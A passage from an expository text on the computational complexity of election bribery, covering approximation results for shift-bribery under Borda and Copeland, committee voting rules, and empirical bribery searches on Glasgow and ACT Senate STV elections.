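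Approximation weakens the protection further under some rules. Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat (2019), in *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery*, show that for one seat, under any rule that awards points by position, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a shift bribe whose cost is within any chosen percentage of the cheapest. The simplest example uses Borda scores with equal prices. Suppose the cheapest bribe moves the briber's candidate, p, up by K places in total. Each place moves one point from a rival to p, so p gains K points and the rivals lose K between them. A rival who starts more than 1.1 × K points ahead of p must lose more than a tenth of K, so there can be fewer than ten such rivals. The algorithm deals with those exactly, then buys another tenth of K places to carry p past everybody else, so the briber overpays by at most 10%.

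By contrast, the same paper shows that under the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a candidate beats head to head, even a rough approximation of the cheapest bribe cannot be computed efficiently under standard assumptions. Among the committee rules, cumulative voting is an easy case, since buying whole ballots greedily costs at most twice the optimum. Sequential PAV and greedy approval voting allow no constant-factor approximation when the briber pays for single approvals, except when the briber only adds them for p. Hardness of approximation is better protection than NP-hardness alone, though the proofs need many candidates and carefully arranged groups of voters.

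Nearly all of the problems in this field are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates. With few candidates, this makes bribery a practical threat under limited and cumulative voting. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true under PAV, and under STV the guarantee is useless even with ten candidates. The better evidence for STV comes from Glasgow's wards, which had 8 to 13 candidates. A search program found bribes there at or near the proven minimum, and a briber with the ballot data and the same free software could have done as well.

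Faliszewski and colleagues (2008) argued that software agents who try to rig an election have neither human intuition nor the ability to solve NP-hard problems. The Glasgow results weaken the claim about NP-hard problems, at least for elections of that size. But a real briber lacks the ballot data. With the Republican primary poll, sampling error alone made the best plans fail more often than not.

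The auditor also has a harder task than the briber, because proving that no smaller bribe works is harder than finding one that does. For the Australian Capital Territory's 2022 Senate election, the smallest known bribe changes about 35 times as many ballots as the auditor's lower bound.
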